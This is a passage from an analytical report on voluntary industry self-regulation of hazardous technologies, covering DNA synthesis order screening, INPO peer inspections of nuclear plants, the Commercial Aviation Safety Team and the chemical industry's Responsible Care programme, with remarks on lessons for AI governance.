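The lack of a gatekeeper explains the synthetic biologists' case fairly well. Their only power over suppliers was as customers, and they may not have had enough of it. But the journals were gatekeepers and still held back almost nothing. A gatekeeper has to be willing to refuse, and one journal's refusal achieves little if another will accept the paper. In 1940 American journals acted through one committee, which is probably why their power over publication mattered so much more then. DuPont was large enough to be an anchor firm, but the framework was a condition it set for itself.

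Low salience can't explain the two biological cases. The editors signed their statement 16 months after the anthrax attacks. SB2.0 took place seven months after scientists announced they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, and the participants had just heard that most DNA suppliers weren't checking orders systematically.

Salience better explains what happened in nanotechnology, where no disaster had occurred. In March 2006, about 100 people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a household spray called Magic Nano. Government scientists then found that it contained no nanoparticles, and the alarm soon faded. That may have shown how little people feared the technology, but the episode also showed how poorly anyone understood its possible dangers. The term "nanomaterials" covered everything from sunscreen ingredients to carbon tubes, so a general promise to be careful gave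 a company little guidance on any particular product.

Editors also struggled to judge vague risks. In *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines* (2003), the Stanford microbiologist Stanley Falkow criticised them for announcing a policy without the guidance needed to apply it. He had told the *New York Times* that he couldn't make such judgements after 50 years of studying microbes, and didn't see how editors could. The advisory board's reversal over H5N1 partly supports him. Yet the biologists at Asilomar were at least as uncertain about the danger, and they agreed on detailed precautions. They could choose between several levels of containment, while an editor who doubted a paper's safety could do little besides print it, cut parts of it or reject it.

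Outside opposition only partly explains how these efforts turned out. ETC Group and its allies campaigned against both SB2.0 and the DuPont framework, but DuPont and Environmental Defense still published their framework two months later. The journals faced no comparable campaign and still changed little. The opponents probably hurt SB2.0 more because its organisers wanted a public vote, which would have looked bad with dozens of groups objecting, whereas DuPont could adopt its own procedure without anyone's consent.

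The difficulty of reaching agreement is a more convincing explanation for SB2.0. More than 300 people attended, including lawyers, philosophers and reporters, and they had one day to discuss security, public understanding, ownership and the organisation of the field. Nobody had settled who could vote. The journal publishers agreed more easily, but their text left the hard decisions to individual editors.

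These groups also lost very little by failing to agree. Editors could still publish, synthetic biologists could still order DNA, and nanotechnology companies could still sell their products. The Asilomar biologists, by contrast, had needed rules before they could resume their experiments. The flu researchers were in a similar position in 2012, and they were the only group in these later efforts to jointly accept a real restriction on their work.

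## How did DNA synthesis companies come to screen their orders?

Companies that make DNA to order began checking their orders in the early 2000s, before any government told them how. In November 2009 two groups of companies each adopted a standard for these checks, and the larger group claimed to hold about 80 percent of the market. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Screening is now normal among large suppliers, though most countries don't legally require it.

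### What the companies sell and what they check

A customer enters a gene's sequence on a supplier's website and pays by credit card. The supplier builds the strand from chemical units called nucleotides, inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and sends it by express mail. Jonathan Tucker counted about 50 companies that made gene-length DNA, most of them in the United States, Germany and China (*Double-Edged DNA*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2010).

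Governments had tried to keep dangerous microbes from terrorists by controlling access to physical samples. Synthetic DNA weakened that approach, since scientists had used it to recreate poliovirus in 2002 and other viruses later. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the US-based Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), says that a piece of a pathogen's DNA is generally harmless by itself and that making a virus from it takes skill.

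Suppliers screen orders in two ways. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check who the customer is and what the DNA is for. If either check raises a concern, someone trained in biology investigates and decides whether to fill the order. Software can't easily do this, because dangerous and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes, so a match often doesn't indicate danger.

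In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory ordered part of the genome of a newly discovered haemorrhagic fever virus from Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company near Seattle. Blue Heron reviewed the order, concluded that it was legitimate (the laboratory was presumably working on a vaccine) and filled it. By early 2010, Blue Heron's software had flagged many sequences from pathogens, but its reviewers had never found a customer with bad intentions. Such customers may be very rare, screening may deter them, or reviewers may have missed one.

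### From separate precautions to two standards

Blue Heron at first checked only its customers, then added sequence screening after the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters. Other suppliers adopted their own methods, and a few refused to screen. In June 2006, a few weeks after the synthetic biologists dropped their boycott plan, the *Guardian* revealed that its reporters had bought a piece of smallpox DNA by mail. None of the suppliers they approached had flagged the order.

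Several companies were already screening orders before this story, so Oye (2012), in *Proactive and Adaptive Governance of Emerging Risks*, overstates the case in arguing that without it the industry would have had no motive to act and would probably not have adopted its later measures. But the story probably did encourage the companies to work together. That summer Blue Heron and six other American and European firms formed a consortium, which worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive.

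Five German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) in April 2007. They agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they had circulated a draft code of conduct. Markus Fischer of the gene synthesis company Entelechon led the work on the code, and Stephen Maurer helped him write it.

In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed a cheaper screening method. Software would check every order against a predefined list of sequences linked to disease, which the companies would update often, and no expert would review the matches. Maurer called the result "a standards war that is a race to the bottom" in the Nature News article *Keeping genes out of terrorists' hands* (excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation). Other companies objected that the proposal was weaker than what they already did, and by September its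 supporters had backed down. The two firms then met secretly with other large suppliers to write a different alternative to the IASB code.

The IASB finished its code at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in early November. All five members adopted it, and Generay Biotech of Shanghai did so soon afterwards, but most other companies were noncommittal. In *Gene-makers put forward security standards*, Lok quotes John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, as saying that the companies might not all sign the same document but that "it's going to come to the same thing." Two weeks later, Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and a standard of their own.

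| | DNA2.0 and GENEART proposal | IASB code | IGSC protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | Mid-2009 | November 2009 | November 2009 |
| **Sequence check** | Fixed list, updated often | Lists of pathogens | Pathogen database and public sequence databases |
| **Expert review of matches** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Who wrote it** | The two largest suppliers | Any company that wished to take part | Five large suppliers, in private |
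| **Outcome** | Dropped | Adopted by its five members and a few others | Adopted by its five founders |

The disagreement over cost and human review was therefore between the IASB code and a proposal that nobody adopted. Tucker found the two final standards "remarkably similar". The IGSC protocol also required members to refuse any order for a complete virus or working toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents, and to keep records for at least eight years.

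The two groups still disagreed about control. The IASB had left technical details to a future panel of experts, and Blue Heron and GENEART didn't want to be bound by a panel that didn't answer to the companies. Smaller firms worried that only IGSC members would have a say in later changes to its protocol. They had some reason to worry, because Engelhardt and Maurer show in a model that established suppliers may be able to keep out new competitors by adopting a high standard. But the IGSC urged every supplier to use its protocol, and there is no clear evidence that its founders wanted to exclude anyone.

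Both groups were still running in 2012. Later policy papers mostly mention only the IGSC, so the larger firms' version evidently became the industry standard.

### Did the drug companies decide the outcome?

Large pharmaceutical companies were the industry's anchor firms. Engelhardt and Maurer list these companies' demand that DNA makers take precautions against terrorism alongside the tuna canners' dolphin-safe policy. The drug companies had good reason to care, since heavy regulation after an attack could have stopped them from using synthetic DNA in their own research. Suppliers were vulnerable to pressure because they were competing hard on price, and the firms with enough volume to automate were driving out the rest. The IASB expected big drug companies to want more than its seal of approval, so it planned to certify suppliers every year.

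There is less evidence that this pressure settled the dispute of 2009. AstraZeneca is the only drug company that Tucker names as requiring its suppliers to screen. He attributes the retreat of DNA2.0 and GENEART to resistance to a weaker method, without specifying whose. Oye asked senior managers at synthesis companies why they followed a voluntary standard, and pressure from drug companies isn't among the reasons he reports:

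- Screening cost little, and few customers went elsewhere because of it.
- A supplier could blame the government's guidance when a customer complained about delays.
- A supplier that had ignored the guidance would be in a bad position in court if its DNA hurt someone.
- Ignoring the guidance would bring bad publicity and invite regulation, especially in Europe.

The last reason is the shadow of hierarchy, the threat that governments will regulate if companies don't regulate themselves. This is compatible with the drug companies' influence, because managers may take a large customer's requirements for granted. Maurer remarked that if companies screen because they can't compete otherwise, screening isn't voluntary. But he helped write one of the standards. *How to Control Dual-Use Technologies in the Age of Global Commerce* (2010), which he wrote with Fischer, was already recommending voluntary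 standards as a model for other technologies two months after the IASB finished its code, so his account of why the standards succeeded deserves some caution.

Engelhardt and Maurer write that in very technical fields, customers may insist that suppliers have a standard but let them decide what it contains. That would explain how customers could push the whole industry towards screening while two groups of suppliers were still arguing over the rules. They also report that idealistic executives drove the effort, and that small DNA companies consistently argued for higher standards than large ones. Both points make the drug companies' role more plausible. The drug companies probably helped to make screening a condition of doing business, while people inside the synthesis companies decided how strict it would be.

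### The 2010 government guidance

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which later reviewed the H5N1 papers, recommended that the US government require suppliers to screen orders. In June 2007 the White House set up a working group of federal agencies, which chose voluntary guidelines instead. Its members worried that binding rules would slow legitimate research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. They also thought the technology was changing too quickly for fixed rules.

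The government published draft guidance in November 2009, nine days after *Nature* reported the formation of the IGSC, and a final version in October 2010. Under the guidance, suppliers would check the customer and the sequence for every order of double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. (A base pair is one rung of the DNA ladder, and a typical gene has a thousand or more.) For the sequence check, officials recommended a method called Best Match, which flags an order only if the DNA resembles something on the government's list of dangerous agents more closely than it resembles anything else in a large public database.

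Loke found it strange that this document was weaker than either private standard. Loke is right that it was weaker on screening sequences, because the list left out some dangerous pathogens and companies looked beyond it under both private standards. The difference was much smaller for screening customers. Robert Mikulak, a State Department official who attended the IASB workshop, expected the government's version to differ from the IASB code only in some details.

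The weakness makes more sense given the officials' main aim, which was to stop people from using synthetic DNA to get around existing controls on listed agents. Matching orders against the list does that. At a workshop in January 2010, scientists and company representatives discussed a more worrying consequence. If the government endorsed a cheaper method, the firms that had wanted fast and cheap screening would adopt it, and the others would have to follow to stay competitive.

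This doesn't seem to have happened among the large suppliers. The final guidance kept Best Match, but IGSC members went on using their stricter protocol. Five years later, the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) reviewed the guidance and found that it had "worked reasonably well". A large majority of the industry was following it.

### Who stayed outside, and what screening costs

The 80 percent figure comes from the IGSC's five founding companies, which claimed about that share of world gene synthesis capacity in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, published by ATUM (formerly DNA2.0). Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News reported instead that they made 80 percent of all synthesised genes, which is a measure of output rather than capacity. Loke attributes 80 percent of the market to four companies, not five. The founders' share was clearly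 large, but nobody seems to have checked it independently. Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still gives roughly 80 percent, although the industry has changed a good deal since 2009.

Market share is also a poor measure of safety. If five of about 50 companies had 80 percent of sales, some 45 others shared the rest. Legitimate customers mostly buy from the big suppliers, but a terrorist needs only one company that doesn't check. In 2010 most of the leading Chinese suppliers had not endorsed either standard. Companies didn't tell one another about orders they had refused, partly for fear of breaking antitrust law and partly to protect trade secrets.

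Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers, including IGSC members, had filled test orders that should have raised concern. The five-year review was more reassuring, but it was about whether companies followed the guidance, and a company can do that and still miss orders it should catch.

Tucker argued that free riding wasn't a serious problem in this industry, because screening was so cheap that a company couldn't undercut its rivals by skipping it, and illicit orders were too few to keep a company in business. But he also described how two leading firms had tried to save the cost of expert reviewers and others feared having to copy them, so evidently some managers thought the savings mattered even then.

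Screening costs may matter more now, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5 in every 100 orders produce a match, and an expert paid $50 an hour spends two hours reviewing each one. Review then costs an average of $5 an order, or 1 percent of the price of a $500 gene, which a supplier would hardly notice. If better machines bring the price down to $100 and the expert is no faster, review costs 5 percent of the price. A supplier with a profit margin of 4 percent would lose money if it kept screening and matched the price of a rival that didn't screen.

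Prices have moved in that direction. A scientist at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks told NPR in *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands* (2019) that he had helped make six genes during his doctorate, which he finished in 2012, and that the company was now making more than 10,000 a month. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction* describes screening as increasingly expensive relative to a supplier's other costs. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis* (2019) attributes part of the expense to poor information about what many sequences do, so experts have more to do. The IASB had planned a shared database to save companies from investigating the same gene repeatedly.

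Customers who insist on screening can offset this cost if they buy enough. Suppose they account for 20 percent of a supplier's sales, and the supplier makes 50 cents of profit on each additional dollar, as in the earlier boycott example. Dropping screening would save the supplier 5 percent of its revenue but lose it profit equal to 10 percent, so it would keep screening. If those customers accounted for only 8 percent of sales, the supplier would lose 4 percent and come out ahead by dropping screening. Oye reported in 2012 that some drug companies were already making DNA in their own laboratories, for speed and secrecy. As more of them do so, drug companies have less influence over suppliers.

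Screening may also encourage people to stop using the big suppliers. Oye found that companies rejected almost all orders from Iran and Pakistan, and that both countries appeared to be building their own facilities. Rob Carlson, a biotechnology analyst, argued in comments for a 2024 meeting that restricting such a widely available technology encourages piracy, and that the 2010 guidelines had already created perverse incentives. He wrote that no data suggest regulating such technologies improves security. His challenge is fair, but there are also no data on how many attacks screening has prevented, and a rule that only delays or discourages most would-be attackers could still be worth having.

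### Rules since 2010

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (2018) announced an updated protocol in January 2018 and revised it again in 2024. Screening still includes expert review. Elegen, a supplier, says in *Biosecurity Screening* that it sorts every sequence into the consortium's risk levels by "automated analysis and manual review" and verifies that every customer is a legitimate researcher.

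The 2010 US screening guidance was for companies that sold double-stranded DNA. Officials were considering new measures by 2019, and in 2023 they broadened the guidance to cover RNA, shorter sequences and customers' own responsibilities. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) gives the new title as *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*.

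A stronger measure followed from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. Tucker had suggested nearly the same requirement in 2010. The government would use its buying power as a very large customer, much as NIH had used its grants to enforce the Asilomar rules. However, suppliers would vouch for their own compliance, with no external auditor.

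President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In May he told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, with better ways to verify and enforce screening, but the deadline passed without a new version. In its published compliance statement, Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, the successor to the company that started screening in 2001, describes the consortium's rules as designed to comply with the revoked order.

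Members of the US Congress have proposed making screening compulsory. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill in 2023, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another in early 2026 that would have the Department of Commerce write the rules. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers in the European Union to screen, subject to approval by the European Parliament and member states. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, has worked with suppliers and others since January 2025 on recommendations for a more uniform standard.

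### Did private screening lead to law or delay it?

Oye concluded that the industry's united response had defused the calls for regulation that followed the *Guardian* story. The timeline partly supports him. The advisory board had called for compulsory screening in 2006, but in March 2026 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still described companies as overseeing the risks voluntarily, an arrangement it considered unsustainable.

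But the industry was only partly responsible for the lack of binding rules. The federal working group had its own reasons for avoiding them, and it began work in 2007, before either private standard existed. Without the companies' efforts, the government might still have issued weak guidance, but to an industry with no agreed practice. Those efforts made inaction look safe, because officials could point to large suppliers that already did more than the government recommended, and no attack had proved the officials wrong.

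Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels have also taken much of what they propose to require from checks that suppliers developed themselves. This is easier than inventing a procedure and forcing it on an unwilling industry. The private standards probably both delayed mandatory screening by some years and made the rules for it easier to write.

The delay did little obvious harm while screening was cheap and a few companies dominated the market, but the harm has grown as prices have fallen and DNA synthesis has spread. In 2012 company managers followed the guidance partly to keep regulators away, but many suppliers have since told NTI that they want assurance that their competitors screen too. A law that applied to every supplier could give them that assurance if someone checked that suppliers obeyed it.

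## Did inspection by fellow operators make nuclear power safer?

It probably did, though nobody can say by how much. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends people from other companies to inspect every plant about every two years. Emergency shutdowns have since become rare, and workers receive much less radiation. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, was also pressuring the plants. Both bodies also missed severe corrosion at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, which came to light in 2002.

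### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made the same mistake. Their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning.

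The accident caused no known deaths or injuries, but it hurt the whole industry. James Ellis, a later president of INPO, testified in 2010 that companies had cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors since the accident. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also caused many of those cancellations, but operators had good reason to fear a second accident at any company's plant. The federal Price-Anderson Act also required each owner to pay up to $5 million per reactor towards the damage from a serious accident anywhere in the country.

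Joseph Rees named his history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared danger. As in the earlier example of two firms, fear of a shared loss wasn't enough, and the industry needed a penalty that depended on each company's own conduct.

A presidential commission on the accident urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". When the commission reported in October 1979, the companies had already incorporated INPO, which began work that December. Rees found that the companies also wanted to avoid stricter regulation by the NRC, so the threat of government intervention was present from the start.

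### How INPO inspects and grades a plant

The best short description of the procedure comes from an inquiry into a different industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and published its findings in 2011. At that time INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies. An inspection went as follows:

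1. INPO put together a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from member companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that one inspection.
2. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. Its members examined operations, maintenance, engineering and training, watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and looked at how managers dealt with known faults.
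3. The team took about a week to write its report, and sometimes another to go over it with INPO's president.
4. INPO briefed the company's chief executive in person, in front of the plant's managers. The company then had to state how it would correct each problem.
5. INPO gave the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5, which meant that the problems were serious enough to close the plant.
6. Once a year, INPO's president met the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

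About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. INPO had last given a 5 in the late 1980s. With 66 sites, seven to ten would get a 3 or 4 each year, embarrassing at most that many chief executives. INPO then congratulated the top-rated plants at a dinner for all conference attendees.

INPO involves chief executives because they can pay for repairs and replace plant managers. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. The comparison is useful because the same company ran both kinds of unit, although the NRC was also watching the nuclear ones.

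INPO reduces the risk that companies will overlook each other's failings by employing permanent inspectors at industry salaries and by barring temporary ones from inspecting their own company's plants. Its directors are industry executives, but Rees found that they rarely overruled the staff. INPO also doesn't lobby, whereas the American Petroleum Institute both lobbied for oil companies and wrote safety standards for them. According to the oil spill commission, industry officials complained that those standards had become so weak that almost every company could easily meet them.

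### Secrecy and insurance

At first, INPO sent every inspection report to the whole industry. After a review in the mid-1980s led by Lee Sillin, a former utility chairman, INPO introduced numerical grades and began sending each report only to the company concerned, so that staff would speak more freely. The reviewers also wanted INPO to name the best and worst plants publicly. This was the only one of their proposals that the industry rejected.

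The NRC can read INPO's assessments, but the public can't, so outsiders can't check whether a plant deserved its grade. An advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader spent nine years trying to obtain INPO reports held by the NRC, and finally lost in 1993 when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Rees conducted more than 100 interviews for his book, but had to get INPO documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned operator subject to freedom of information law.

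Plants with good grades cost less to insure. Their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the operators own jointly, covers damage to the plants, decontamination and interruptions to power production. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office. An operator that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and none has ever left. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry at least $1.06 billion in property insurance, so an operator that lost its NEIL cover would have to find another insurer or risk its licence.

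Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Trout (2025), who favours specialised insurance for AI developers, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's demands outweigh this effect. NEIL should do better than most insurers, because it has INPO's grades and its owners pay for one another's accidents. But it covers the operators' own losses, not harm to the public, for which the Price-Anderson Act limits their liability. The public benefits mainly because an accident that released a lot of radiation would probably also wreck the plant, which NEIL would have to pay for.

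### Peach Bottom, 1984–1989

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for years. Inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems there in December 1984. The *Peach Bottom chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, which campaigns on reactor safety, records 431 shortfalls, 141 of which involved staff performance. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low".

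The regulator, the NRC, had no more success at first. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 after repeated errors by licensed operators, and criticised their complacency. On 31 March 1987 it ordered the company to shut down both reactors.

The oil spill commission writes that INPO's concerns prompted this order, but the NRC gave a different account. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Victor Stello (1988) explained that the agency had received information that month about operators sleeping or leaving the control room area unattended, and that it issued the order after its investigators confirmed this. INPO had known for more than two years that the company was running the plant badly, but had not managed to get the problems fixed or the plant closed.

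INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart, and a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned its recovery plan. In January 1988, according to Three Mile Island Alert, Pate wrote that the company's basic approach to managing the plant hadn't changed and probably wouldn't. Later that month Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) assured the NRC that it was acting on INPO's findings and Pate's recommendations. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February after a scathing INPO report became public (Three Mile Island Alert, 2019), and other executives also lost their jobs. In October, the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

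The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). It allowed the plant to restart in April 1989. By then, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, or 200 times the fine (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*). Closure was by far the most expensive penalty, and only the regulator could order it. INPO contributed by convincing the company, and probably the regulator, that new equipment and procedures wouldn't be enough without new managers.

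### What improved after 1979?

Ellis gave figures for the typical American plant in his 2010 testimony.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Over 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Combined radiation exposure of workers | Baseline | About one-sixth of the baseline |

The first measure mainly reflects reliability. A reactor that runs at 91 percent of capacity instead of 63 percent sells 44 percent more electricity, so its owner profits from good maintenance even if it doesn't care about safety. Automatic shutdowns are closer to a safety measure, since each one means something went wrong, but they also interrupt sales. The fall in radiation exposure is a real safety gain, though for workers rather than for people living nearby.

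Accidents that could harm the public are too rare to show a clear trend. American reactors had operated for a little over 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before Three Mile Island, and for roughly 3,000 more by 2010 without another core melting. If the true risk had been one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years all along, there would have been a 12 percent chance of a meltdown in the first 400 and a 37 percent chance of none in the next 3,000. The chance of both is about 5 percent, so the record suggests that reactors became safer but doesn't prove it.

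### INPO or something else?

Every American operator joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare with its members, but plants abroad allow a rough comparison. In the mid-1980s INPO itself found that American plants were performing worse than those in Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland, so operators could evidently reach a higher standard without INPO.

The NRC did much more inspecting than INPO. By 2010 it was spending about $800 million a year on reactor safety, while INPO's whole budget was $99 million. The NRC had full-time inspectors at every plant, and after Three Mile Island it had ordered changes to equipment, training and emergency plans. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits NRC interventions with restoring a good safety culture at several plants, meaning that workers felt free to report problems and managers dealt with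 them. The group is a critic of the NRC and considered the agency's own safety culture at least as bad as that of the troubled plants.

Better equipment and longer experience also helped, and so did changes in the electricity business. When states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, many owners could no longer pass the cost of an idle reactor on to customers. Companies that ran several reactors bought plants from smaller owners and could spread good practice across their plants.

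INPO probably made the most difference in areas where a regulator is at a disadvantage. An NRC inspector can check whether a plant meets the rules, but someone who runs a similar plant is better at noticing when a crew's work is barely adequate. INPO also shares lessons from each plant with all the others, without naming the plant. The industry had failed to share lessons this way before Three Mile Island. The NRC has accepted certain INPO programmes as a way of meeting its own requirements.

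### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers repairing the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor found a hole about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten away about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was still holding in the high-pressure cooling water. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost water much faster than Three Mile Island did, and its safety would have depended on its emergency cooling.

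The corrosion had gone on for several years. INPO would normally have inspected the plant twice every four years, so its teams had chances to discover that managers were putting off cleaning and inspecting the lid. The NRC had also missed the problem, although its inspectors worked at the plant full-time. In 2001 the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to check for cracks by the end of the year, but let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general later concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced this decision.

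Davis-Besse had been producing electricity reliably, and the NRC's published indicators showed no serious problems. A plant can improve its output for a while by postponing inspections, so it may be becoming more dangerous even when its reliability figures are good. Peer inspectors can also overlook the same problems as the people they inspect. Dried boric acid was a familiar nuisance at plants of this type, and experienced staff had come to see it as a housekeeping problem.

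The plant stayed closed for two years. INPO published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004 and began paying more attention to how managers weigh safety against production. Ellis acknowledged in 2010 that a series of errors could still defeat both the NRC and INPO.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

American aviation differed in making the government a full partner. In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the rate of fatal airline accidents within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and federal agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue this goal, with one leader from government and one from industry. Its analysts look for common causes in accident and incident data, propose remedies, and estimate how much risk each would remove and what it would cost. The members then agree on which remedies to adopt, carry out their own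 parts voluntarily and check the results.

The Conversation's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) attributes aviation's success to shared data, to cooperation between companies, workers and government, and to an understanding that companies don't compete on safety. The team does not grade its members and has no equivalent of INPO's meeting of chief executives. It works best when a remedy is cheap compared with an accident, because a member that refuses to act faces little pressure from the others.

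The team credits its work with most of an 83 percent fall in the fatality risk of American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. That claim is hard to test because flying was already becoming safer. According to the oil spill commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The accident rate per flight had so fallen by about 97 percent before the team existed. A federal rule issued in 2000 also required airliners to carry one of the team's most important remedies, a device that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground.

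The American figure also leaves out accidents abroad, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Collecting data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found that aircraft had been recorded passing too close together near that airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

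### How private were these arrangements?

Neither arrangement fits Loke's definition of self-governance, because government is too closely involved. The aviation team is a partnership between government and industry. INPO comes closer, since private companies pay for it, staff it and set its standards. But it meets the NRC four times a year and tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants, and its strongest sanctions depend on the NRC's power to close a plant and on compulsory insurance. In most of Loke's cases, private actors made rules first and governments followed, whereas the nuclear companies added stricter standards when a government regulator already existed.

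The electricity industry also tried a voluntary scheme without a regulator behind it. Utilities opposed federal rules on coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power stations, and offered a voluntary plan instead, so the Environmental Protection Agency held off on regulating. In 2008 an ash dam in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons of sludge. The Tennessee Valley Authority owned the dam and also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected.

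Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary schemes. They draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, and conclude that industry groups could help reduce the risks of advanced AI by using the companies' expertise and money. INPO is evidence for the point about expertise, because it can match industry salaries when a government agency often can't. But Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which they think such groups were key to improving safety, so their cases can't show how often voluntary schemes succeed. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. Both industries already had a regulator that could ground an aircraft or close a reactor before the companies set up these groups.

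## Did the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduce harm?

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of safety and environmental codes, doesn't seem to have reduced routine pollution. During the 1990s, American chemical companies in the programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than companies outside it, and possibly more slowly. There is some evidence that the programme reduced serious accidents among its members, but the size of that effect is very uncertain. It probably helped the industry's reputation.

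### From Bhopal to a condition of membership

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King put the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000, and some other estimates are higher. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called the disaster an issue for the whole industry. Some insurers evidently agreed, as they became reluctant to cover any business that involved chemicals, even if it posed no danger to the public.

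The Canadian chemical producers' association launched Responsible Care in 1985. Its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), followed in October 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a company with a good record couldn't restore its reputation alone. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

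The programme eventually spread to about 60 countries. According to *Voluntary Codes*, many national programmes were less rigorous than Canada's, and in many countries a company could belong to the industry association without taking part. In the United States, participation was a condition of membership.

### What members promised

American members accepted ten principles and six codes. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, fire and leak prevention, workers' health, transport, and customers' use of chemicals. They contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

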